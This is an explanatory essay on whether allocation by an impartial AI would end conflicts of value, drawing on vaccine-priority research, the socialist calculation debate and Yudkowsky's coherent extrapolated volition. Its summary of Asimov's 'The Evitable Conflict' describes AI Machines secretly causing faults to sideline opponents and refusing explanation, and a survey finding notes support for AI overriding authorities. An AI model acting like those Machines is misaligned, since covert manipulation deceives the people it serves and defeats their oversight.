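# Would allocation by an impartial AI end conflicts of value?

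## What the question is

Allocation means deciding who gets which scarce resources, or what those resources are used to produce. Governments allocate vaccines and school places, firms allocate money and machines, and nearly every such decision leaves somebody with less than they wanted. Much of the resulting conflict seems to come from self-interest, as when an official favours his own region or an owner holds out for a better price. This gives rise to the hope that a disinterested planner, meaning a decision-maker that gains nothing from the outcome, would end disputes about values too, leaving only a technical problem with a correct answer. The hope is older than the computer, and people now place it in artificial intelligence.

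Surveys suggest that many people think AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives, but that few want it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs regular international surveys about AI, and its report for 2025, *How the World Lives with AI*, draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Of these, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. In a later round with 1,103 people, most of them under 35, almost the same share (36.6%) rated AI above representatives as a decision-maker, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide community matters for them. About half preferred an AI that explains the issues while they decide. One reason, which at least 45% of every demographic group endorsed, was that the decision affects humans, whereas the AI "is not affected at all".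 Some people therefore object to the lack of a personal stake that leads others to favour AI.

One government has already acted on a modest version of the hope. In September 2025 Albania put an AI system called Diella in charge of public tenders, in which private companies compete for state contracts. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). A year later investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Whatever they find, Rama's promise covered only corruption, not what Albania ought to buy or for whom.

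### Interest, fact and value

A province receives a thousand doses of vaccine, and three thousand people want one. If the official in charge sends every dose to his home town, he creates a conflict of interest, in which people clash because they want things for themselves or their own group. If an honest official replaces him and consults experts who want nothing for themselves, the experts may still have a dispute of fact about which age group spreads the disease most, and so about which plan would prevent the most illness. Even if they settle it and the citizens accept every figure, the citizens may disagree about who should come first. Some may favor the old because they are most likely to die, and others the young because they have most of their lives ahead of them. This is a value conflict, a disagreement about what is worth having or what is fair, and it can persist when nobody involved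 stands to gain.

Not all scholars define these terms this way. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, an essay in the sociology of conflict, defines a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between two parties' preferences over the distribution of a scarce resource. That definition would cover the citizens as well as the crooked official. The essay does treat disagreement over values as separate, and says it makes conflicts of interest fiercer. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, includes clashing interests in what it calls a value conflict. If the term is that broad, removing self-interest removes some value conflict by definition. Under the narrower definitions, the hope that an impartial AI would end value conflicts is a claim that could be false.

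An impartial planner has no home town, so impartiality would deal with the official's favouritism, but it would not help the experts, who were already impartial. They need better information, as real experts have. Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka (2024), in *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 94 studies that used mathematical models to plan the use of scarce vaccine. In 70 of these, the modellers looked for the plan with the fewest deaths. In 47 of the 70, they favoured starting with older and vulnerable people, along with health workers where the model included them. In the other 23, they concluded that vaccinating younger people with more contacts would save more lives in certain circumstances. The modellers in all 70 shared an aim but made different assumptions, such as how many weeks ahead to look or how fast the vaccine would arrive. Better data would narrow a good part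 of that gap.

The remaining question is whether the citizens' dispute would survive under an impartial planner. Real people seem to resemble these citizens. Luyten, Tubeuf and Kessels (2022), in *Rationing of a scarce life-saving resource*, surveyed 2,060 Belgians in October 2020, before trials had shown that any Covid vaccine worked. They told respondents to consider what was fairest to society, not their own advantage. Each respondent then chose ten times between two imaginary candidates for a dose, who differed in such things as age, chronic illness and whether they would infect one other person or ten. The respondents with usable answers fell into two camps. The larger, with 1,058 people, chiefly wanted to vaccinate heavy spreaders and slightly favoured the under-60s. The other 886 chiefly wanted to protect people who were already ill and favoured the over-60s. A respondent's own age,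 finances or essential job did not predict the camp, which Luyten and colleagues take as a sign that self-interest was not driving the choices. Some of the split may still come from disagreement about facts. The survey stated that vaccinating spreaders would slow the virus, but anyone who doubted this had a reason to choose the sick whatever their values.

American surveys give more mixed evidence on self-interest. Persad, Emanuel and colleagues (2021), in *Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization*, questioned 4,735 adults in two surveys and found people over 65 less likely than younger people to put healthy over-65s among their top four priority groups (23.7% against 39.1% in one survey, 23.3% against 28.8% in the other). But Gollust and colleagues (2020), in *US Adults’ Preferences for Public Allocation of a Vaccine*, found that over-60s were more likely than under-30s to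 give people aged 65 and over high priority (84.0% against 70.9%). Persad and colleagues suspect that wording explains the difference, since their own question specified *healthy* older adults. They also found considerable agreement, with 93.6% of respondents in one of their surveys placing health workers in the top four, so value conflict need not affect every part of an allocation.

### How a computer allocates

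A computer that allocates needs three things from the people who set it up, and Stuart, Fraser-Hurt and colleagues (2022), in *How to do (or not to do)… health resource allocations*, explain them for health budgets. The *decision variables* are the quantities under the planner's control, such as the number of doses for each age group. The *constraints* are limits that any plan must respect. The *objective function* is a formula that scores every possible plan, so that the computer can search for the highest score, or the lowest if the formula counts something bad. For vaccine the whole problem can fit on one line:

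minimise infections, subject to: doses for under-65s + doses for over-65s ≤ doses available

Stuart and colleagues illustrate the search with invented figures. A health service has $10 million to spend on one disease. If it spends all of it on treatment, there will be 2,250 cases. Moving $1 million to prevention reduces that to 2,200, so the computer keeps the change and tests another. An even split reduces cases to 1,900. Moving more money to prevention leaves too little for treatment, and cases rise again, to 2,100, so the computer selects the even split. Practical algorithms handle many more variables and search faster, but they automate the same process.

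None of it can start until someone has written the objective function. The choice, as Stuart and colleagues put it, depends on what one considers most important, and on paper the alternatives can look almost identical. In *The role of childrens’ vaccination for COVID-19* (2022) the two candidates are, in simplified notation:

infections = z₁N₁ + z₂N₂ + …

deaths = f₁z₁N₁ + f₂z₂N₂ + …

Here N is the number of people in each age group, z the fraction of them who would catch the disease under a given plan, and f the fraction of those infected who would die. The formulas for the two aims differ only in the factor f, but that can reverse which age groups go first. Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues found that most of the models that minimised deaths put the old first, while 41 of the 48 that minimised infections put the young first. A planner could also combine the two formulas, but somebody would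 have to choose the weights. Constraints can also reflect values. Stuart and colleagues give the example of requiring that at least a certain number of adolescents have their diabetes under control, whatever the effect on the total.

The most thorough illustration comes from the United States. Islam, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*, divided the population into 17 groups by age, health, job and living conditions. They then compared 17.5 million ways of vaccinating those groups in up to four phases, having first discarded billions of plans that could not be best. Their model gave these totals for the end of 2021, with the plan of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for comparison:

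| Plan | Deaths | Years of life lost | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's plan | 652,000 | 11.6 million | 56.4 million |
| Fewest deaths | 651,000 | 11.6 million | 56.2 million |
| Fewest years of life lost | 657,000 | 11.5 million | 55.3 million |
| Fewest infections | 695,000 | 11.9 million | 54.2 million |

Before rounding, the fewest-deaths plan does better than the CDC's on every measure. Anyone who cares about any of these outcomes has a reason to prefer it, and a computer can find such improvements without anyone taking a side. Choosing among the other three plans does require taking a side. Counting years of life instead of deaths moves about 16.5 million people, aged 75 and over with other health conditions, from the second phase to the third. In the model, this saves about 77,000 years of life but results in about 6,000 more deaths. The model doesn't determine whether that exchange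 is a good one, which is the same question about old and young that the citizens disagreed over.

### Why efficiency does not pick a winner

Economists call an allocation *Pareto efficient* if no change to it would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. This test avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so it sounds like the neutral standard an impartial planner needs.

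In the simple case where each of the thousand doses protects only the person who receives it, the test rules out waste. Leaving fifty doses in the freezer fails, because fifty more people could be protected without making anyone worse off. But the test doesn't rule out favouritism, because any list of a thousand willing people passes if adding one person means removing another. The list could be the thousand oldest, the thousand youngest or a thousand drawn by lot. The crooked official's list also passes, because once every dose has gone to someone in his home town, sending one elsewhere would leave a resident worse off.

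Contagion slightly narrows the choice of plans, because a dose for someone who spreads the disease widely can also protect people who get none, but more than one plan remains. Islam and colleagues applied the same idea to aims instead of people. A plan passed if no other plan did better on one aim without doing worse on another, and several very different plans passed.

### The calculation debate and the positions it left

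Economists argued about central planning long before anyone could build a machine to do it. After the First World War, the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath proposed planning an economy without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that without private ownership of land, machines and materials, these would have no market prices, and planners would have no rational way to choose between uses for them. This began the calculation debate, over whether an economy without markets in capital goods can allocate rationally. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a public board could set the prices itself and correct them as stocks rose or fell. Friedrich Hayek restated the objection in 1945, arguing that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people and no single mind ever holds them all. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), who side with Mises in *The Socialist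 Calculation Debate*, quote the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled that Lange had once seemed the clear winner but conceded in 1990 that Mises was right. They add that computing power has since helped to reopen the debate. They set aside whether socialist ends are desirable and argue only about the means. That limits what the debate can decide here, since whether a planner can meet Mises's challenge doesn't depend on whether people agree on the ends.

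There are three positions on allocation by an impartial AI. Some people think it would end conflicts of value, because what look like conflicts of value are really the result of self-interest or ignorance. Followers of Mises and Hayek hold that no planner, however well-meaning, can know enough to allocate well. Others think conflicts of value would remain even if people were neither selfish nor ignorant, and that people would still have to settle them by a procedure they accept as fair.

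The answer depends largely on whether people with nothing to gain would still disagree about who should get what. If they would, it is unclear whether anyone could calculate the AI planner's aim, or derive it from everybody's preferences, without taking a side. Hayek's objection raises a separate doubt about whether an AI could obtain knowledge that he thought no central body could have. Replacing officials with an AI may also fail to remove self-interest from allocation, because people still build the machine, own it and write its objective function. That worry applies even to an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the aims its designers or users intend, since they may intend to favour themselves.

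## The case that an impartial planner would end the conflict

The hope that good administration could replace politics goes back at least to the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon. In 1816, as Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels recounts in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Saint-Simon declared that politics was the science of production and predicted that economics would absorb it completely. Engels explained how this might happen in his own *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880). He thought that states exist because one class holds another down. Once society as a whole owned the factories and land, there would be no class left to hold down, and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". Somebody would still have to decide how much coal went to each furnace, but Engels expected this to be a matter of running production. His account deals with conflict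 between classes and leaves open whether members of a single class could disagree about what is fair.

American engineers took up a similar idea during the Great Depression, without the class struggle. Howard Scott, who led the organisation Technocracy Inc., wanted technical experts to run North American industry in place of politicians and businessmen. His movement proposed to abolish money, measure the cost of each good by the energy needed to make it, and give every adult an equal share of "energy certificates" to spend. Engineers would decide what to produce based on what people bought. But giving everyone an equal share was a judgment about fairness, which the engineers could not have derived from measurements of energy.

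Jacque Fresco, an American designer who died in 2017, gave computers the role that Scott had given engineers. He founded The Venus Project, whose *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?* describes his "resource-based economy", in which computers would survey the world's resources, energy and technology and arrive at "equitable and sustainable decisions" about distribution, with no advantage to any nation or group. A critical article, *The Venus Project* (2015), quotes the organisation's answer to the question of who would make the decisions: "No one does." The plan models these decisions on engineering. An engineer works out how thick a bridge's cables must be from the load they will carry, and nobody feels outvoted by the result. According to a Venus Project text reproduced in *A Global Holistic solution*, most of today's problems are technical in this way and need methods,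 not personal opinions. The critic complains that the plan becomes vague at this point. Measuring how much water a valley holds does not determine an equitable way to share it.

Isaac Asimov imagined such a system in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict". Computers called the Machines run the world economy, and unemployment and war have disappeared. But Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small faults, such as people losing their jobs because of bad information from the Machines. When he asks why, the Machines reply that "the matter admits of no explanation". Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains that no one can check their work because earlier computers helped to build them. Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, whose members want people to run their own affairs. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes instead that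 the Machines are causing the faults deliberately, to ease these opponents out of influential jobs while doing as little harm as possible. This doesn't trouble her, because she thinks the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity and people do not.

Calvin credits the Machines with knowing which aim is right as well as how to reach it, which is more than Fresco claimed for his computers. If there is a fact about which aim is right, and a machine can find it, then every value conflict is a kind of ignorance and a clever enough planner could end it. But Asimov also included a dispute that the Machines don't resolve. The Society's members object to being managed at all, and the Machines outmanoeuvre them without changing their minds.

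### The argument in four premises

Together these writers suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Most disputes over allocation come from self-interest or ignorance.
2. A machine has no interest of its own in who gets what.
3. A capable enough machine removes the ignorance.
4. Whatever disagreement is left is small, or will disappear as people learn more and think for longer.

The strong version of the conclusion is that an impartial and capable planner would leave no value conflict. The weak version is that it would end most of the present conflict, though some disputes about values might remain. The strong version depends on the fourth premise, which the weak version hardly needs. Even a small remaining value conflict would make the strong version false.

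The weak claim has considerable merit, because people often present their interests as principles, which makes a conflict of interest look like a conflict of values. The political scientist James Hanley gives an example in the Independent Institute's *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, an essay that rejects planning by AI. American steel producers want a tariff because it protects their profits, but they will argue that a strong steel industry is vital to national security. A planner with no stake in steel would have no reason to present a profit motive as a security concern. But Hanley expects the producers to find allies who own no steel mills and sincerely believe the security argument. Removing the producers' influence would weaken the campaign for the tariff, but these allies would still disagree with people who care more about cheap steel.

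Some of the conflict also comes from ignorance, as it did when the vaccine modellers agreed on saving lives but disagreed about how. Hayek raised the question of whether a machine could gather the facts. Even if it could, and had no home town or campaign donors to favour, it would still need an objective function. Hanley asks whether the programmers should count all lives equally or give more weight to the young, and he sees no way to show that one answer is objectively correct. A machine that counts deaths is as impartial as one that counts lost years of life. To answer Hanley, a defender of the strong claim has to show that people would come to agree on which to count.

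### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known attempt to work out what such agreement would mean comes from research on aligning AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) sought an aim for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He didn't want the programmers to impose their moral opinions on everyone else, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

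He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is box B, since that is what he would choose if he knew the facts. To extrapolate a volition, the AI would model a person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change if they:

- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
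- thought faster, and so reached conclusions that would otherwise take them much longer;
- were more the person they wished they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred, the AI would not count the wish to kill;
- had "grown up farther together" with other people, because people develop their views by living and arguing with others.

People's extrapolated wishes would also determine which of their desires should count, and whether to replace the whole procedure with a better one.

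The AI would next look for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition from others. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would give less weight to a wish that was hard to predict, contradicted itself, or was so far from the person's present views that they could not understand it. It would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than away from one.

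Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. Some people disagree because they have guessed differently about facts or reasoned badly, and others because of impulses they would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. In the vaccine dispute, a citizen who favours the old only because he wrongly thinks the disease never kills the young would change his mind, and so might one who resents young people but wishes he didn't. But Yudkowsky's reasons don't show that two well-informed, clear-thinking and kindly citizens would agree if one counts lives and the other counts years of life.

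The recent essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that Putin probably wouldn't still do terrible things with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to hold on to power, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact. If that is right, a lot of cruelty comes from people's circumstances rather than their settled values. This supports the weak claim more than the strong one, because people who all wish for futures that are not terrible can still wish for different ones.

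Yudkowsky accepted that people's wishes might not cohere, and that the AI might then find nothing that humanity "wants" in his sense. He insisted that it must not force an answer. Where humanity's course was unpredictable, it should leave options open. If the whole result was too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He also accepted that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", one person who could look at the outcome and veto it.

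His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses pizza to illustrate leaving things open. If people agree that they don't want to be destroyed but disagree about toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. This works because everyone can have a different pizza. A scarce dose of vaccine can go to only one person, and it expires unused if the AI doesn't allocate it. Arbital's closer example is of two people who want juice and a helper who can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind they both like. If there is none, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". The coin toss can be fair, but it is needed only because the two people still want different things.

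Yudkowsky, who made the most famous convergence proposal, has had limited confidence in it from the start and does not hold the strong claim. In the 2004 essay, he called the text "already obsolete" and said he might scrap the idea within a year. In the Arbital version, he still treats the proposal as the ideal aim for a superintelligence that its builders can align perfectly, but considers it much too hard for a first attempt. He also thinks everyone's extrapolated wishes are unlikely to agree on everything. In a note added in 2023, he accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to combining people's wishes through a negotiation in which each person has a small chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. If 1% of people truly wanted to create hell for everyone else, the others might give them control of all resources to avoid the risk that one of them becomes dictator. Yudkowsky concluded that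 humans with ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement the proposal anyway.

### If goods stopped being scarce

The conflict could also end without agreement if there were enough for everybody, because nobody would have to choose between the old and the young. Something like this happened with Covid vaccines in the United States. Officials argued over priority groups in the winter of 2020–21, but every adult was eligible by late April, and the order of priority stopped mattering even though nobody had settled who deserved to go first.

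Jackson (2026), in *Could AI enable successful socialism?*, imagines the same thing happening to nearly everything. A journalist who favours free markets, he accepts Mises and Hayek's case against central planning, but wonders what would happen if robots did the work and a superintelligence did the planning. If food, medicine and surgery became almost free, people would have little reason to exchange things and perhaps no need for money. He quotes Elon Musk's prediction of a "universal high income", with which anyone could have any goods they want, and notes that Marx also thought distribution according to need had to wait until production had grown enormously. Fresco's plan promises goods to everyone without money, though according to a sympathetic summary, also called *The Venus Project*, this depends on how much energy is available.

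The usual reply is that some things stay scarce however much the robots make. They can build more houses but not more seafront in the same bay. Only one person can win a race, and nobody can give full attention to a million people or live two lives at once. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this kind, whose value depends on having what others lack, *positional goods*. Jackson's own examples support this. He suspects that for billionaires money is mostly a scorecard, which ranks people however rich they all are.

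Fresco answered that people learn greed and rivalry from living with scarcity, so those who grew up with plenty would care less about rank. A defender could add that losing a sea view matters far less than going without medicine, and that people can seek distinction in different fields. These reasonable answers support the weak claim, but they only deal with what people want for themselves. Jackson also quotes Musk as saying that his only motive for accumulating assets is to help make life "multi-planetary". Someone with that aim could use almost any amount of steel and energy, however little he wanted for his own comfort. An equally unselfish person might want the same resources left in the ground. More production might not end their dispute, since the project can grow with the supply.

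### How many people would hand over the decisions

Surveys can measure how many people find an impartial machine attractive, though not whether the argument is sound. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans surveyed would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a late 2025 survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, in which 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an AI control of most policy, while 49% were opposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that found the results alarming, sponsored the survey.

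These figures are far above the 3.7% in CIP's 2026 survey who wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. The surveys covered different people and different decisions, but the answer options probably contributed to the gap too. Rasmussen asked about replacing lawmakers with an AI. CIP also let people choose to decide for themselves with help, and given that option, only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them. Some support for rule by AI may therefore come from people who are fed up with their representatives and would rather have more say themselves.

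Opinion is divided on whether AI would be impartial. When CIP asked who would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, almost 40% of respondents chose an AI and about 31% a person, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026). In the same article, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warns that chatbots can seem neutral even when expressing a contested view. Americans are more sceptical. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults, 32% had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical ones, so some respondents evidently think an unbiased decision can still be wrong.

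The most telling result for the strong claim comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. CIP's *Democracy and AI* summarises an earlier round, in which 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Some of those who answered "never" may have doubted the AI's accuracy. The others disagree with the 28% about who ought to decide, and a more accurate machine wouldn't settle that. Unless one side changed its mind on reflection, as Yudkowsky's procedure allows, putting an impartial AI in charge would itself provoke a value conflict.

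## Mises and Hayek: good will does not supply knowledge

Fresco's computers were to survey the world's resources and then work out how to use them. Mises thought that no planner could do the second without markets, however honest the planner or complete the survey. He gave his reasons in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) and expanded them in *Socialism* (1922).

Both texts describe a society that owns all its *capital goods*, meaning the land, machines and materials that people use to make other things. For Mises, it could be run by anyone from a monarch to an assembly of every citizen. He also allowed it a small market. The state hands out coupons for consumer goods, and people trade what they receive. For example, a teetotaller might trade his beer for a beer drinker's soft drinks. If people regularly trade one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners know how they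 value one relative to the other.

### Why capital goods need prices

People who know what they want can value consumer goods directly, and under simple conditions they can value the means of production too. A farmer living alone can decide whether to keep more cattle or hunt more, because there are few steps between his work and the food it produces.

Production in a modern economy takes many more steps. A tonne of steel can go into a tractor, a hospital or a machine for making other machines, and engineers can build each of these in many ways. Mises asks whether a society should build a new railway, and along which route. To compare two routes, the planners must weigh iron, coal and machinery against many kinds of work. They can't subtract hours from tonnes, so they need a common unit.

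Satisfaction can't be that unit, because Mises held that people can rank the things they want but cannot measure how much they want them. Engels had proposed hours of labour, and expected people to manage "quite easily" without any other measure of value. Mises replied with two products, P and Q, that both use a raw material which takes one hour of labour per unit to obtain:

P: 8 hours of work + 2 units of material = 10 hours

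Q: 9 hours of work + 1 unit of material = 10 hours

They cost the same by Engels's accounting. But if the material is scarce, P costs society more, because it uses twice as much of something other producers could have used. Hours of labour also differ in quality. An hour of a surgeon's work is worth more than an hour of a porter's, but the planners cannot tell how much more without seeing what people pay for each.

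Money prices provide the missing unit. Suppose one railway route needs 1,000 extra tonnes of steel and the other needs 50,000 extra hours of work. At $800 a tonne and $20 an hour, the steel costs $800,000 and the work $1 million, so the first route is cheaper. If steel rises to $1,200 a tonne, the second route is cheaper. The price might rise because shipbuilders are bidding for the same steel. The railway company then has to take their bids into account, even if it knows nothing about ships. A firm that cannot make a profit at current prices learns that others can put its materials to better use.

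The most disputed step is Mises's claim that such prices can arise only from exchange between owners. When one owner sells coal to another, both stand to gain or lose. If the state owns both the coal and iron industries, it is only moving its own coal from one to the other, and the figure its clerks write down does not come from a bargain.

Some socialists suggested telling state managers to act as if they were owners. Mises objected that the hardest decisions are about which firms should grow and which should shrink, and that investors make these at their own risk. He argued that if the state gave capital to whichever managers promised the highest return, the most optimistic and least cautious managers would get it. Lange later argued that a planning board could find workable prices without private owners.

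If Mises was right, planners could order a railway but could not find out whether its materials would have done more good elsewhere. He allowed exceptions. In a society where nothing changed, planners could keep using the last market prices. State firms in a market economy can use the prices around them, and he thought Soviet planners did the same with foreign prices. This makes his argument hard to test against history, because the society he had in mind covers the whole world and has no outside prices to use.

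### Even angels could not do it

Mises separately argued that managers with no ownership stake in a state firm would lack initiative, since they would not bear its losses. An impartial machine might escape that objection, but his case against socialism didn't depend on it. In the 1920 essay he granted, for the sake of argument, that everyone under socialism would work as hard as they did under competition, but argued that they would still have no way to measure the result.

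Mises argued before Hayek that planning would fail even if incentives were no problem. Elsewhere in *Socialism*, he wrote that even angels, "if they were endowed only with human reason", could not form a socialist community. He said the obstacle was intellectual, not moral. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* nevertheless credits Hayek with going beyond Mises by making this argument.

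If prices can come only from trade between owners, the condition about human reason leaves at most a narrow opening for a superhuman planner, because even a cleverer planner would have nobody to trade with.

Mises thought that the search for profit made prices informative, and that without it "the mechanism of the market loses its mainspring". This is almost the reverse of the view of self-interest behind the hope for a disinterested planner. Owners need not be selfish for prices to be informative. A charity that runs a coal mine to pay for a hospital has the same reason as a miser to sell to the highest bidder. But there must be many separate owners, each with something to lose.

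### Wine and oil

Mises conceded that some decisions need no calculation. In his 1920 essay, a socialist society can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. It can also decide whether it wants 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, and "the will of the economic subjects involved" settles the choice. In the 1922 version he wrote, "The will of some man would decide." Economic calculation starts only when the planners look for the best way to produce what somebody has chosen.

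The example contains two different comparisons. Preferring more wine to less is like preferring the vaccine plan that beat the CDC's on every measure, while choosing between wine and oil is more like choosing between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life. Mises thought a society could decide such things "very easily", and it can in the sense that no calculation is needed, but the decision is harder if half the people want wine and the other half want oil.

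The 1920 wording, at least in English, suggests that the people concerned share a will. In the later wording, one man decides, and Mises does not explain why the others should accept his decision. He left this out on purpose, saying that it did not matter for his argument how a community forms its will, or even whether it can.

He stated, without defending the view, that ultimate ends are "a matter for conation and not for cognition", which means that people will them and do not discover them. If so, Asimov's Machines could not know what was good for humanity, because there would be no such fact. He also accepted that his own argument therefore gave no reason to change their minds to people who wanted socialism on ethical grounds and were willing to be poorer for it.

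Mises also accepted that prices don't settle everything. If a power station would spoil a waterfall, the accounts can include the lost income from tourists but not the lost beauty. Somebody has to weigh the beauty directly, in a market economy as well as a socialist one.

The choice of ends depends on calculation somewhat more than Mises made it sound. Before anyone can choose between 1,000 hectolitres of wine and 500 of oil, somebody has to know that these are the alternatives. If the same land and labour could produce 900 hectolitres of oil, some people who chose wine would change their minds. By Mises's own account, the planners could not work this out. Citizens might then quarrel over a choice they do not face, and part of what looked like a value conflict would be a mistake about what the land and labour could produce.

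### What Hayek thought planners could not know

Hayek was more concerned with the missing facts than with the missing unit. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he grants that if one mind knew every resource, every method and everybody's preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. His objection, the *knowledge problem*, is that no single mind ever knows all this.

Hayek had in mind knowledge of particular circumstances, as distinct from the scientific knowledge that experts can gather. One person knows of a machine standing idle, and another of a ship about to sail half empty. Such knowledge is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. A ministry could collect statistics, but statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions must be left to the "man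 on the spot".

The man on the spot has the opposite problem, since he knows little about what is happening elsewhere. In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A food company that has heard of neither event sees the higher price and might switch from cans to glass jars. This affects the price of glass, and then of whatever can replace glass. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarcer.

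Hayek's argument applies even if nobody is selfish or lies to the ministry, because people who want to report what they know may be unable to. Hayek's 1968 lecture *Der Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren* ("Competition as a Discovery Procedure") describes much of their knowledge as an ability to spot opportunities, which they can use only once they have learned from the market what other people want. This is close to what is now called *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words.

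In a postscript to Mises's essay, the economist Joseph Salerno insists that Mises thought socialist planning was literally impossible, not merely worse for lack of scattered knowledge. Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the information could conceivably solve the allocation problem by giving each scarce resource a number that reflected its importance to the whole plan. If Hayek is right, a great deal depends on whether a planner, human or machine, could ever obtain that information.

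Some of those facts are about what people want. Hayek wrote of resources serving "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Better information would help a planner who doesn't realise how badly a village needs a well. But even a planner who knew exactly how much everybody wanted everything would not have enough to satisfy them all, and would still have to decide whose wants came first.

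### A ranking of everything

Hayek had written about that decision a year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), and people often merge the two arguments. He points out that phrases like "the common good" are too vague to settle any particular course of action. To direct all of a society's resources by a single plan, the planner must be able to compare everything that anybody needs, such as a school in one town and a bridge in another. That takes what he calls a "complete ethical code", in which every need of every person has its place. No such code exists, and people in a free society have never had to agree on one because they make most of these choices separately.

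Hayek compares people who vote for planning without agreeing on its aims to a group who commit themselves to a journey before deciding where to go. Every member of a parliament might prefer some plan to none without any particular plan winning a majority. People then grow impatient with parliament and want planning "taken out of politics" and given to experts. But the experts cannot find a ranking of aims in the facts either, so they impose their own. A general can leave politics aside because his one goal is to win, but an economic planner has no such single goal until somebody has ranked the competing ones.

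This describes the problem of the objective function fairly exactly, though Hayek wasn't thinking of computers. In the 1968 lecture he distinguished the two difficulties: a planned economy can use only the knowledge of those who run it, and everyone in it has to serve one ranking of ends. He added that a mind with full information could choose any possible combination of goods and hand them out "as he saw fit". Solving the first problem therefore would not solve the second.

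Hayek thought the second argument holds even if everyone is an altruist. He called it "of minor importance" whether people care about themselves or about others, since nobody can take in more than a tiny part of what everyone needs. A nurse and a teacher who want nothing for themselves can still conflict over money as much as two selfish people would. The nurse sees patients waiting in corridors and wants a new ward, while the teacher sees children who can't read and wants a new school.

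But Hayek's reason proves less than he needed. If the nurse and the teacher disagree only because each has seen different people suffer, their conflict comes from ignorance, and a machine that could show both of them the patients and the children might bring them to agree. His remark that people have never had occasion to form common views on such matters has a similar weakness, since it leaves open whether they would form them if given the occasion. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's wishes is, in effect, an attempt to provide that occasion.

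The conflict lasts only if the two still weigh the same needs differently once they know all about them. Hayek believed they would, and he denied that the welfare of millions could be measured on one scale. A strict utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, would disagree. A society of strict utilitarians would agree on its scale of values, at least in outline, and would face only the knowledge problem. But actual altruists do not all share one theory, as the split among the Belgians in the vaccine survey suggests.

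The 1944 argument is strong against proposals to plan a whole economy for people as they are now, but it doesn't show that better-informed people could never agree.

### Markets rank ends too

Hayek's remedy was to let people follow their own values with their own resources and act together only where they agree. The nurse could give to the hospital and the teacher to the school. One objection is that people who own more can then do more to follow their values. Suppose two people want the last dose of a medicine. One has $1 million and offers $500, while the other has $100 and offers half of it. The first gets the dose, just as he would if someone had decided that his need was greater.

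Mises did not deny this. In *Human Action*, his treatise on economics, he compared spending to voting and wrote, "The rich cast more votes than the poorer citizens." Hayek, in his 1968 lecture, conceded that markets do not generally meet the needs most people consider more important before the less important ones.

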